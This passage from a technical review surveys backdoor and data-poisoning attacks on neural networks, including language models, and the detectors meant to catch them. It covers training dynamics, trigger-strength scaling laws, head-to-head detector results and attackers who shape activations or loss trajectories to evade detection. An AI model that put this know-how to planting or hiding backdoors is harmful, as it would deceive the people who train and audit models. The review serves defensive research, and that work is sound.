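It would be a bigger problem for Feature Space Singularity Distance, which relies on a common starting point. In a wide random network, different inputs can start at distances that also grow as $\sqrt{N}$, which could hide the movement that training causes. This is an inference from the scaling, and the detector's experiments did not vary the training regime.

Researchers also disagree about how much features change in the lazy regime. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that hidden features can evolve in this regime, whereas earlier work found them static in infinitely wide networks. It tracks the last hidden layer of a two-layer network trained on text. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) says fixed-kernel descriptions are insufficient for networks with small starting weights, because the weights in some layers change by an amount comparable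 to their initial size.

### When features start to move

A network can also begin in the lazy regime and leave it later. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) divides training into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training data using the hidden layer's random initial features, while the hidden layer changes little. Then, with suitable weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, the gradient reaching the hidden layer becomes informative, and each hidden unit starts to learn a feature independently. In the last stage, the units interact and learn the features that are still missing.

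In a network like this, the loss changes before the hidden features do. A defender who saved checkpoints only until the training loss flattened would have the full loss trajectory but might miss most of the feature learning. Telltale needs extra epochs after convergence to collect loss fluctuations, and a feature-based detector might need them to capture this later feature learning.

Sample size can determine whether the later movement happens. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose inputs are random $d$-dimensional vectors. The label depends on only a few directions in the input space, and learning a feature means aligning the network's weights with these directions.

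In one example, a single neuron must find a hidden direction from inputs labeled with the square of their component along that direction. The theory predicts that gradient descent from random starting weights needs about 6.0 samples per dimension, and simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions agreed well with this prediction. The best efficient methods need 0.5 samples per dimension.

Learning is slow just above the threshold. In a run with 17.5 samples per dimension, the training loss fell while the neuron was still poorly aligned with the hidden feature, and the neuron aligned with it only later. Montanari and Wang attribute the delay to a change in the curvature of the loss. With enough data, a downhill direction that points towards the hidden feature appears early in training, and gradient descent takes time to follow it. They prove that this direction appears, but they link it to the later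 behaviour of gradient descent through a heuristic argument supported by simulations.

This delay probably doesn't affect ordinary backdoors. The delay applies to directions whose average component does not depend on the label, such as the squared one, where positive and negative values give the same result. A dirty-label trigger appears only alongside the attacker's label, so its average differs between labels, and the network can learn such a direction within a few steps. A trigger that matters only in combination with other content could be slower to learn. Montanari and Wang did not study poisoned data, so both points are inferences.

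Other work links the timing to settings that the defender can choose:

- **Noisy labels.** *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) considers training that adds fresh random noise to the labels. It proves that all $m$ hidden neurons leave the lazy regime, with high probability, at step $384\sqrt{\log m}\,/\,(\sigma^2\eta^2\sqrt{m})$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\eta$ the learning rate. Halving the learning rate makes this four times later. Poisoned labels stay the same from one epoch to the next, so they would not necessarily have this effect.
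- **Regularisation.** *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) studies networks that rely on a shortcut before they learn more useful structure. The delay is proportional to $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log(V_{\text{sc}}/V_{\text{st}})$, where $\lambda$ is the effective strength of regularisation and the two $V$ terms measure the size of the weights that each solution needs. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the delay. Layers near the output change first, so a defender who recorded only an early layer would see the change late.
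- **Raising the learning rate again.** *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* proposes this as a way to induce feature learning on demand. A defender might use it to make feature trajectories more informative, though the proposal is about learning from changing data and not about detecting poison.

A trigger is also a shortcut, but if the poisoned labels are wrong, training doesn't push the network to stop using it, because the trigger predicts those labels. The comparison fits clean-label poison better, since the weight on a clean-label trigger eventually faded in the linear example.

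### Feature learning makes backdoors cheaper

The analysis by Seddik and Seddik of how strong a trigger must be shows that an attacker can also benefit from feature learning.

There are two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, with average inputs $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same Gaussian noise around each. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the $+1$ class, adds a trigger $\alpha v$ to each sample and changes the label to $-1$. Here $v$ is the trigger's direction and $\alpha$ its strength. Since the classes are equally large, the poisoning rate over the whole training set is $\pi/2$. The model is a single quadratic neuron:

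$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c$$

The vector $u$ is the direction of the learned feature, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the neuron responds to it. The analysis fits $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ by least squares with unlimited data. Setting $\beta$ to zero leaves a linear classifier, which represents a network without feature learning. To represent feature learning, the analysis fixes $u$ at the direction that overlaps most with the trigger, after allowing for the noise.

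In the linear model, the poisoned samples tilt the weights against the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test input lies a distance $\alpha$ along the same direction, so its output changes in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. In the quadratic model, $\beta$ is itself proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and the neuron multiplies it by the square of the trigger's strength. The output changes in proportion to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the attack success rate constant as the poison becomes rarer, the attacker therefore needs

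$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{(linear)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{(with feature learning)}$$

The table applies the formulas to a case where the clean classifier is 93% accurate and the attacker wants a 90% success rate. Strengths are in standard deviations of the noise along the trigger. The formulas are exact only in the limit of rare poison and strong triggers.

| Poisoned share of the source class | Linear model | With feature learning |
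|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 250.7 | 18.8 |

From the first row to the second, the required strength increases by factors of 10 and about 3.2, respectively. Feature learning doesn't raise the maximum success rate, which is about 98% for both models in this case. Poisoning also doesn't change clean accuracy to first order in $\pi$, so an accuracy test would reveal very little.

The choice of $u$ favors the attacker, since a real network has to learn that direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters together on 10% poisoned data, the learned direction reached 95% of the maximum overlap with a trigger of strength 4 and 64% with one of strength 16. The attack success rate was within 0.03 of the best possible.

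Partial overlap is enough because the quadratic effect dominates once the overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum. This threshold is 32% at $\pi = 1\%$ and 10% at $\pi = 0.01\%$. A frozen random direction in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images typically has only about 4% of the maximum overlap, so a network that keeps its initial features behaves almost like the linear model.

### What the experiments support

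Seddik and Seddik tested the formulas on artificial data and on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The strength needed for 60% and 90% attack success followed the predicted slopes, close to $-1/2$ and $-1/4$. But the models in this test trained on 10,000 random points from Gaussian distributions with the same averages and covariances as the pictures, not on the pictures themselves. The test therefore shows that the formulas work with limited data, but not that they hold for real images. It also covered only values of $\pi$ from 1% to 36%, which excludes the very rare poison where the difference between the two laws matters most.

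Their table of success rates gives these values at $\pi = 1\%$:

| Data | Clean accuracy, lazy / rich | Attack success at $\alpha = 1$, lazy / rich | Attack success at $\alpha = 5$, lazy / rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 93% / 93% | 8% / 8% | 33% / 70% |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 85% / 97% | 15% / 97% | 59% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or coat | 94% / 97% | 7% / 95% | 25% / 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ship or bird | 66% / 71% | 33% / 53% | 42% / 99% |

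The paper describes attack success as uniformly higher with feature learning, but the weakest trigger on artificial data is an exception. The two models tie at 8% there, and at $\pi = 5\%$ the linear model is slightly ahead, 12% to 10%. In theory, the two models' clean accuracies should be almost equal, but they differ by 12 percentage points on MNIST. The models must therefore differ in more than their response to the trigger, which makes the gap in attack success harder to interpret.

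Another experiment trained the same neural network in both regimes. A weaker trigger was enough for the feature-learning version at every poisoning rate on all four datasets. This is better evidence that the effect extends beyond a single neuron, although it doesn't establish the exact exponents.

Seddik and Seddik connect their result to language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that attack success depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples and much less on their share of the data. The theory explains only part of this finding, because both of its laws require a stronger trigger when the corpus grows and the number of poisoned documents stays the same. For a corpus 16 times larger, the linear law requires a trigger four times as strong, and the feature-learning law requires one twice as strong.

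The analysis doesn't test any detector. It is reasonable to infer that the regime in which hidden features can reveal poisoning also lets weaker triggers work, but nobody has measured which effect matters more. A comparison with spectral signatures suggests that the attacker could benefit greatly. Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires a separation of about 24 standard deviations when 1% of a class is poisoned, and this distance also grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. In the example above, a trigger just strong enough for the linear model would meet this condition with a separation of 25.1, while one just strong enough with feature learning would fall far short at 6.0. This comparison uses separation in the inputs themselves, and a network's learned features might separate the samples further.

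### Training length

Longer training can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, even if accuracy doesn't suffer. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, fine-tuned the language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa to classify text. They saved checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 steps and tested several detectors on each, some using output probabilities and others using hidden features.

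The models had converged by 3,000 steps, and the validation loss didn't rise afterwards. Detection still got worse with further training in almost every case, and the false positive rate worsened more than AUROC. The exception was the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, which began to outperform the study's own detector beyond 10,000 steps. That detector averages an input's features over all layers and measures how central the result is among the training samples.

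The experiment scored each checkpoint separately, so it did not use trajectories. But it shows that an earlier checkpoint can contain information about unfamiliar text that the final one has partly lost, which is a reason to save checkpoints. For poisoned data, no single training length is likely to suit every detector, because Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on the first few epochs and Telltale on the last.

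### Learning rate

If steps are small, changing the learning rate mainly changes how far along its path each sample is at a given epoch. In the linear example with the weaker trigger, suppose one epoch normally covers one unit of time. After 20 epochs, a poisoned sample's output is about $-0.94$, close to its label of $-1$. At a quarter of the learning rate, it is only about $-0.1$. A detector tuned to the usual timing could misclassify this sample as a difficult clean one, or clean samples in a slow run as poisoned.

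Clean models have caused false alarms for a related reason. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a detector that examines a fine-tuned language model's weights without running the model. The method subtracts the original model's weights, measures how strongly the difference acts on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, and compares the result with those from several clean fine-tuned models. A high score suggests the model has learned to respond to a particular trigger word.

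Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the detection threshold, so the method wrongly flagged both. Khilar had set the threshold using clean models all trained with the same recipe. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models reduced the false alarms from two of six clean models to none. The rescaled method still detected every backdoored model in the run, though the score of one trained at twice the usual rate fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

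The evidence comes from one artificial task and models with at most 0.5 billion parameters, and the detector uses weights instead of features. Still, a trajectory detector could fail in the same way if the defender calibrated it on one training run and used it on another. BaDLoss avoids this because its trusted samples train alongside the suspect ones, so any change in the learning rate affects both. A feature-based detector could also train on both together, or divide each sample's movement by the typical movement of trusted samples.

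### Unusually weak or strong backdoor training

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested how well detectors find backdoors when an attacker controls the training and varies its intensity. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa with three types of trigger on two datasets, then ran three detectors that inspect the finished model.

| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stopped |
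|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 70% attack success |
| Moderate | 3% | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 70% attack success |
| Aggressive | 3% | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 200 epochs |

Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, a detector based on weight statistics went from catching all the backdoored models to catching none.

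Conservative and aggressive training defeat detectors for different reasons. Two of the detectors search for a trigger by lowering the loss on the attacker's label. After conservative training, the loss at the true trigger was still about 5.0 in one example, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector that found the trigger might not recognise it. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, so the search had little gradient to follow. The larger weight changes also made these models unlike the examples the weight-based detector was trained on.

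Yan and colleagues did not record trajectories, and the attacker in their study has more control than one who can only contribute data. When the defender runs the training, the attacker can't choose the learning rate or the number of epochs, but still controls the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger. Those two quantities changed the order of learning in *BackdoorBench*, which measured losses.

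How the poison is spread over the training run also matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that when each batch contained more poison, the model had to see more poisoned samples in total for the attack to be equally successful. The paper suggests this is because success also depends on the number of training steps that contain poison. An attacker who scatters samples through a dataset may therefore need fewer of them, and each step would then give a defender who monitors gradients a weaker signal.

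### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

Most of the theory above starts from random weights, but many defenders fine-tune a model that already has useful features. Graldi and colleagues found that such a model can become effectively lazy. They divided TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs, into a sequence of tasks. When each task had many classes, features learned on the first task were useful for the others, and beyond a certain $\gamma_0$ the network's features stopped changing on later tasks. With only two classes per task, the features continued to change.

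The hidden features of clean samples may therefore change very little when the new task resembles the old one. This could help a defender, because a poisoned sample that needs a new feature would stand out. But if the pretrained model already represents the trigger well, for example because it is a common word, the output layer could learn the backdoor without much change in the hidden features. Graldi and colleagues used no poisoned data, so their results don't show which case is more common. Activation-matched finetuning found a signal in hidden features within a few dozen steps of backdoor training, which suggests that at least some backdoors do change those features.

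In fine-tuning, inputs also lack a common starting point, because a pretrained network already places different kinds of input in different regions. An input's features can therefore be far from those of noise images even if they didn't move during fine-tuning. To measure movement, a defender would have to subtract each input's features under the pretrained weights.

Clean samples can also determine whether the poison works. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on small sets of poisoned examples alone failed to install a backdoor. Mixing the same poisoned examples with clean ones that used the same task and format installed one reliably. They observed this in several settings, including an image classifier and misaligned behaviour in language models. They argue that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous, and that the model learns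 from the clean ones that the trigger separates the two behaviours.

The linear example works in a similar way. If the model trains only on the two poisoned samples with $\alpha = 3$, their output goes straight to $-1$. The output for an untriggered input is $-0.1$, so the sign is wrong with or without the trigger. Adding the 98 clean samples changes the untriggered output to $+1$ and leaves the triggered output at $-1$, so the backdoor works. The clean samples also create the detour described earlier.

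A poisoned sample's path therefore depends on the whole training set. A defender who trained only on a suspicious batch could miss both the backdoor and the path that would have revealed it. Testing the batch alongside representative clean data would be safer.

### Contrastive training without labels

Contrastive learning creates two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it differently, and trains a network to give them similar representations. Many variants also push the representations of different pictures apart. Someone else can then use the trained network as a starting point for a classifier.

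When contrastive training uses no labels, a detector can't look for samples that move from the class they resemble to the class on their label. Alex and colleagues expected BaDLoss to struggle in this setting, but hidden features may be more useful because contrastive training shapes them directly.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT*, use them to find poisoned samples while training is still in progress. The attacker takes pictures of the target class and adds a trigger, and the network tends to give all the triggered pictures nearly the same representation. After each epoch, the detector computes the local density around every training sample:

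$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{d_k(x_i)}$$

where $d_k(x_i)$ is the distance from sample $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The samples with the highest density become suspects. Some clean pictures also have close neighbours, so the detector measures each suspect's average distance to ten trusted pictures from each class. It clears those that lie near some class and keeps those that lie far from all of them.

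The detector repeats this at successive checkpoints, keeping only the samples it flags every time, until the set stops changing. It then adds other samples with similar features to catch poison it missed. In one run that Zhu and colleagues plotted, this took place between epochs 100 and 140.

This method is closer to a feature-trajectory detector than the loss-based methods are, because it uses each sample's hidden features at several checkpoints. But it only checks whether a sample remains suspicious and ignores how fast and in what direction its features move, so two samples could reach the same dense cluster by very different routes and receive the same result.

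Zhu and colleagues tested it with 1% poisoning, three contrastive methods and three image datasets. In the main experiment, the trigger was a change to the picture's frequencies. The results for SimCLR, one of the three contrastive methods, were:

| Dataset | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, clustering and retraining | Attack success, DIFT | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
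| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 47.4% | 2.0% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 0.7% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 5.3% | 50.2% | 45.9% |

Detection accounts for only part of this improvement. After DIFT finds the poisoned samples, it fine-tunes the network to push their representations apart, then resumes training on the remaining data. Without the fine-tuning, attack success on CIFAR-10 was still 86.4%. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary classifiers, where removing the poison partway through training and continuing on clean data for 100 epochs left the backdoor intact.

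Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why poisoned representations cluster. It puts an upper limit on the distance between two representations, and this limit is supposed to shrink as the backdoor gets stronger or the poison more common. Their proof does this through the factor $1 - \gamma^2(C-1)/C$, where $\gamma$ is the poisoning rate and $C$ the strength of the backdoor. At 1% poisoning, this factor stays between 0.9999 and 1 however strong the backdoor is, so it barely lowers the limit. The limit also grows with the number of training steps. The evidence for the clusters is therefore experimental, and how early they form in other contrastive methods or at lower poisoning rates has to be measured.

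## Does training history add anything to the finished network, and can an attacker hide from it?

Recording training history is worthwhile only if it reveals poison that a defender couldn't find more easily without it. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018, are now weak baselines for this comparison, because newer detectors extract much more information from a finished network or train a network in an unusual way that makes the poison stand out.

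### Detectors that don't need the history

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that the layer at which poisoned and clean samples separate varies from attack to attack, so their detector, *FLARE*, uses every layer. A layer of an image network produces feature maps, each showing where one pattern occurs in the picture. For each map, FLARE takes the least probable activation given the map's usual mean and variance. It joins these values into one vector per sample, compresses the vectors and splits the dataset into two clusters. It leaves out the last few layers if the clean samples would otherwise break up by class. FLARE then flags the cluster that holds together over the wider range of densities, because samples that share a trigger tend to pack tightly.

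FLARE needs no trusted data, and on CIFAR-10 it added 180 seconds to a training run of 1,365 seconds. At 10% poisoning, it detected more than 95% of the poisoned samples in 21 of 22 attacks and 80.5% in the other, with false positive rates of at most 0.27%. However, raising one threshold from 0.03 to 0.04 increased the false positive rate on the label-consistent attack from zero to 34%.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, use gradients with respect to the activations of a finished network. For an input $x$ with label $y$, they calculate how the network's score for that label, $f_y$, would respond to a small change in the activations $h_p$ at each of the $P$ positions in a layer, and average the results:

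$$g(x) = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial h_p(x)}$$

These vectors point in similar directions in a clean class, but in the attacker's target class, poisoned and clean samples form two groups. The detector looks for classes whose vectors are unusually spread out, then removes the samples whose direction is far from a trusted sample's. With ten trusted samples per class, it averaged a 96.7% detection rate and a 0.17% false positive rate over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. One trusted sample per class was enough to detect over 90% of the poisoned samples in many attacks.

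Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that poison may not stand out in a normally trained network, because the signal may be weak or the attacker may have suppressed it. Their method, confusion training, trains a network on the suspect data together with trusted samples that have random labels and a much larger weight. The random labels break the link between ordinary content and labels, but the link between the trigger and the attacker's label survives because the trusted samples contain no trigger. The method then flags the samples whose given labels the network still predicts. For CIFAR-10, it needs 250 to 2,000 trusted samples.

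ASSET, published in 2023, also changes the training and needs trusted data. As Gao and colleagues describe it, ASSET lowers a loss on the trusted samples, then raises the same loss on the whole suspect dataset. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean samples, so mainly the poisoned ones end up with a high loss.

Mechanistic anomaly detection has a broader aim, which is to flag outputs that a model reached through an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, take noisy training steps around the finished weights to produce many slightly different copies, $w_1, \ldots, w_T$. They record the loss of each copy on a new input $x$, using the model's own prediction $\hat{y}$ as the label, and on $n$ trusted samples $z_i$. The basic score is the average correlation between the two series:

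$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_t\big(\ell(x, \hat{y}; w_t),\, \ell(z_i; w_t)\big)$$

Suppose a trusted sample has losses of $(0.1, 0.3, 0.2)$ under three copies of the model with changed weights. An input with losses of $(0.2, 0.6, 0.4)$ has a correlation of 1 with the trusted sample, and one with losses of $(0.5, 0.4, 0.6)$ has a correlation of $-0.5$. The second input responds differently from the trusted sample to the same weight changes, which suggests that the model processes it differently.

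These series look like loss trajectories, but the defender creates them after training. The method therefore needs no checkpoints or training data, though it takes far more computation than an ordinary prediction. In tests on backdoored language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, its AUROC was always at least 0.98.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, had less success with a wide range of detectors, mostly based on hidden features. They fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when other names did. One detector, which also had access to unlabelled test data, averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Using a wider set of names made detection harder on most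 tasks, so earlier detectors had probably been relying partly on recognising the names.

### Head-to-head comparisons

The most direct comparison comes from Telltale's developers. Gao and colleagues ran all three detectors on the same versions of CIFAR-10, and gave trusted data to ASSET and confusion training but not to Telltale. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate:

| Attack and poisoning rate | ASSET | Confusion training | Telltale |
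|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, 0.05% | 90.7% / 1.5% | 12.0% / 8.3% | 95.5% / 0.6% |
| Patch that works on one source class, 2% | 73.4% / 37.5% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 97.6% / 0.5% |
| Adaptive blending, 0.3% | 65.3% / 24.6% | 93.5% / 4.9% | 95.3% / 2.0% |
| No poison | – / 37.0% | – / 6.6% | – / 1.2% |

Telltale had the best figures in every row. Its detection rate was less than two percentage points above confusion training's on two of the three attacks, but confusion training missed most of the Narcissus samples. Hou and colleagues found that confusion training also flagged nothing in the label-consistent attack, so it may have a general problem with clean-label poison.

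Other comparisons favour detectors that don't use training history, but the only history-based detector they include is Anti-Backdoor Learning. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, its isolation step averaged a 43.5% detection rate on CIFAR-10, against 96.7% for their own method. Their figures imply that they set the step to flag 10% of the dataset, whereas its designers isolated 1%. ASSET averaged only 20.3%, but Yuan and colleagues caution that they ran it on a different network from the one originally used.

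Keenan and colleagues used the models and published results of *BackdoorBench*, at a 5% poisoning rate. They rated each defence by adding 1 to the fall in attack success, subtracting the fall in clean accuracy and halving the result, so a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, Anti-Backdoor Learning averaged 0.67 and the best of the older defences averaged 0.83. Among the versions of functional attribution that judge inputs one at a time, the best averaged 0.93. However, they gave each inference-time detector, including their own, the threshold that maximised its rating, which a defender couldn't know in advance. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, functional attribution's lead was smaller, with a score of 0.63 against 0.59 for the best older defence.

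Readers can't safely combine scores from different papers. Activation clustering detected 99.5% of BadNets samples in Hou and colleagues' tests and none in Yuan and colleagues' tests, although both used CIFAR-10, 10% poisoning and closely related networks. None of these groups compared Telltale or BaDLoss with FLARE, activation gradients or functional attribution.

### What the history itself contributes

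Even if Telltale did better in a direct comparison, that wouldn't show that training history was the reason, because the detectors also differ in what they measure and how they cluster it. To isolate the effect of history, researchers would have to test the same detector on the whole trajectory and on the endpoint alone. None of the studies described so far does this for poisoned data.

Telltale partly tests whether training history helps by comparing two lengths of it. Detection was worse with the full series of losses than with only the losses after convergence. Those later losses still covered many epochs, so it's unclear whether the loss from the final epoch would have been enough.

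SEEP has a different gap, because it compares training history alone with history plus the final hidden features but doesn't test the final features alone. The closest thing to a fair test is Rabanser's work, in which disagreement between checkpoints predicted errors better than the final network's confidence did. That work used predicted labels and no poisoned data, and the two scores also differed in form.

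A loss trajectory can reveal more than the final loss without adding anything to what a defender could learn from the finished network. In the linear example with the weaker trigger, the final loss is zero for both poisoned and clean samples, while the full trajectory shows the poison's detour. But the finished weights also reveal the poison, because they show that a poisoned sample's ordinary content contributes $+1$ to its output and the trigger contributes $-2$.

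### When the backdoor is harder to learn

Hou and colleagues argue that many detectors assume a network learns a backdoor more easily than ordinary features, and that this assumption often fails. They tested two attacks on CIFAR-10, each in three versions. One sends every triggered picture to a single class, an all-to-all version sends triggered pictures of each class to the next class, and an untargeted version gives each poisoned picture a random label.

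With a single target, attack success approached 100% within the first ten epochs. In the all-to-all versions, it stayed below the accuracy on clean pictures, and in the untargeted versions it was close to zero. These results are average predictions on triggered pictures, not loss trajectories of individual training samples, but they fit the explanation given earlier for triggers that work on only one source class. In an all-to-all attack, the label depends on both the trigger and the picture's class, so the network has to recognise both.

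An untargeted attack gives the network even less to learn. If the labels are uniformly random over ten classes, recognising the trigger can lower the average loss on the poisoned samples only to $\log 10$, or about 2.30, the loss from uniform guessing. To go lower, the network must memorise individual samples.

This failure also affects methods that don't look for low losses. In the same paper, confusion training detected at most 15.5% of the poison in any all-to-all attack and at most 10.5% in any untargeted one. FLARE detected at least 95.8% in every all-to-all attack and at least 80.5% in every untargeted one.

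Trajectory methods could reasonably treat unusually late learning as a signal too. When Yuan and colleagues used Anti-Backdoor Learning to flag the tenth of the data with the lowest loss, it caught 2.5% of the poison in one all-to-all attack and 0.08% in another. A random tenth would have caught about 10%. The poisoned samples must therefore have had higher losses than most clean ones, so the method was searching the wrong end of the loss range. BaDLoss might do better because it looks for samples learned either unusually early or unusually late.

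Telltale avoids the assumption differently, by using losses from after convergence, and it performed well against triggers that work on one source class. Gao and colleagues describe all-to-all backdoors as a variant of the types they tested, but they didn't test all-to-all or untargeted attacks, and neither did Alex and colleagues in their work on BaDLoss.

Slow learning also doesn't explain every failure. Hou and colleagues used the complete Anti-Backdoor Learning procedure to remove backdoors. It cut the success rates of seven all-to-all attacks from 56–94% to about 12%, but three single-target attacks still succeeded 65% to 85% of the time. The complete procedure can work without finding most of the poison, which may be why it did better on all-to-all attacks than its isolation step.

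### Innocent anomalies

A search for samples that the network learns late can also flag clean ones that are rare, difficult or mislabelled, because the network tends to learn those late too. The problem is especially severe for an untargeted attack, because its poisoned samples are mislabelled pictures with a trigger added.

Yuan and colleagues measured how mislabelled pictures affect a detector that uses no history. They took clean CIFAR-10 pictures from other classes, gave them the attacker's target label and ran the activation-gradient detector on the result:

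| Mislabelled clean pictures added | Detection rate | False positive rate | Approximate number of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 0.02% | 9 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.04% | 18 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.8% | 810 |

The last column assumes 45,000 clean pictures. The false positives rise almost in step with the number of mislabelled pictures, and the researchers confirm that the detector removes both mislabelled and poisoned pictures. Removing both does little harm if the goal is a cleaner training set, but the flags alone can't distinguish careless labelling from sabotage.

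Rare samples are a greater concern because the model needs them. BaDLoss could remove too many of them from small classes, and Alex and colleagues' main results wouldn't show it because they give only overall accuracy. Telltale had a false positive rate of 0.18% on the German road signs, which is about 70 of some 39,000 pictures. The largest class has 2,250 pictures and the smallest has 250. If the false positives were spread evenly, they would make little difference to any class, but if they all came from the smallest class, it would lose 28% of its data.

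A low overall false-positive rate can hide similar problems in finished-network detectors. FLARE wrongly flagged 2.89% of a clean copy of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 pictures each. That is about 2,890 pictures, or almost six classes' worth, and Hou and colleagues don't say which classes they came from.

### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers can design poison whose hidden features resemble those of clean samples, as in adaptive blending (first table above). This attack had already evaded spectral signatures, activation clustering and two related detectors when Gao and colleagues tested it, but Telltale caught most of the poisoned samples. FLARE detected 92.1% of the poisoned samples in a similar attack, with a false positive rate of 1.05%. Under adaptive blending on CIFAR-10, activation gradients detected 89.3% of the poisoned samples, while Anti-Backdoor Learning caught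 almost none in the same tests.

This kind of concealment can weaken the backdoor. Adaptive blending succeeded 74% of the time in Gao and colleagues' test and 66% of the time in Yuan and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, while ordinary blending succeeded almost every time in both. But on Tiny ImageNet, adaptive blending succeeded 96% of the time.

An attacker who controls the training can hide a backdoor more thoroughly. Keenan and colleagues tested detectors on a language model trained to make its activations on triggered prompts look like those on ordinary prompts. The backdoor still worked every time. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.66, TED, which follows inputs through the layers, had 0.91, and functional attribution had 1.00. However, the model's designers had tried to fool detectors that use activations, which gave functional attribution an advantage because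 it uses losses.

Telltale's result needs the same qualification, because the attack targeted differences in hidden features at the end of training, not differences in losses over time. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Alex and colleagues report a test against an attacker who knew how their detector worked and tried to evade it. Alex and colleagues say that an informed attacker could exploit BaDLoss by making poisoned samples follow the same loss trajectories as clean ones.

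Such a match can arise by chance. In the linear example with the stronger trigger, the loss at $t = 1$ is 0.073 on clean samples and 0.066 on poisoned ones, and the model fits the labels of both groups at almost the same time. A detector that records only losses could barely separate the two groups, even though the model relies on completely different parts of the input for each.

Matching a whole trajectory should be harder than matching its endpoint, since the attacker has to match it at many checkpoints in a training run that someone else controls. But Qi and colleagues assume that an attacker may know the network's design, the training algorithm and the possible defences. Such an attacker could simulate the run in advance, so the extra difficulty has to be measured.

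Pichler and colleagues proved that no detector can catch every possible backdoor, so a practical question is how much effectiveness an attacker must sacrifice to stay hidden. Yuan and colleagues measured this for a detector based on activation gradients, using deliberately weakened clean-label attacks. The standard version caught none of the poison, even in an attack that succeeded 88% of the time. A version that compares each sample with 200 reference directions instead of one caught over 99% of the poison in that attack and in a weaker one that succeeded 51% of the time, though in the weaker case it also flagged 11% of the clean samples. Only the weakest attack, which succeeded just 12% of the time, escaped both versions.
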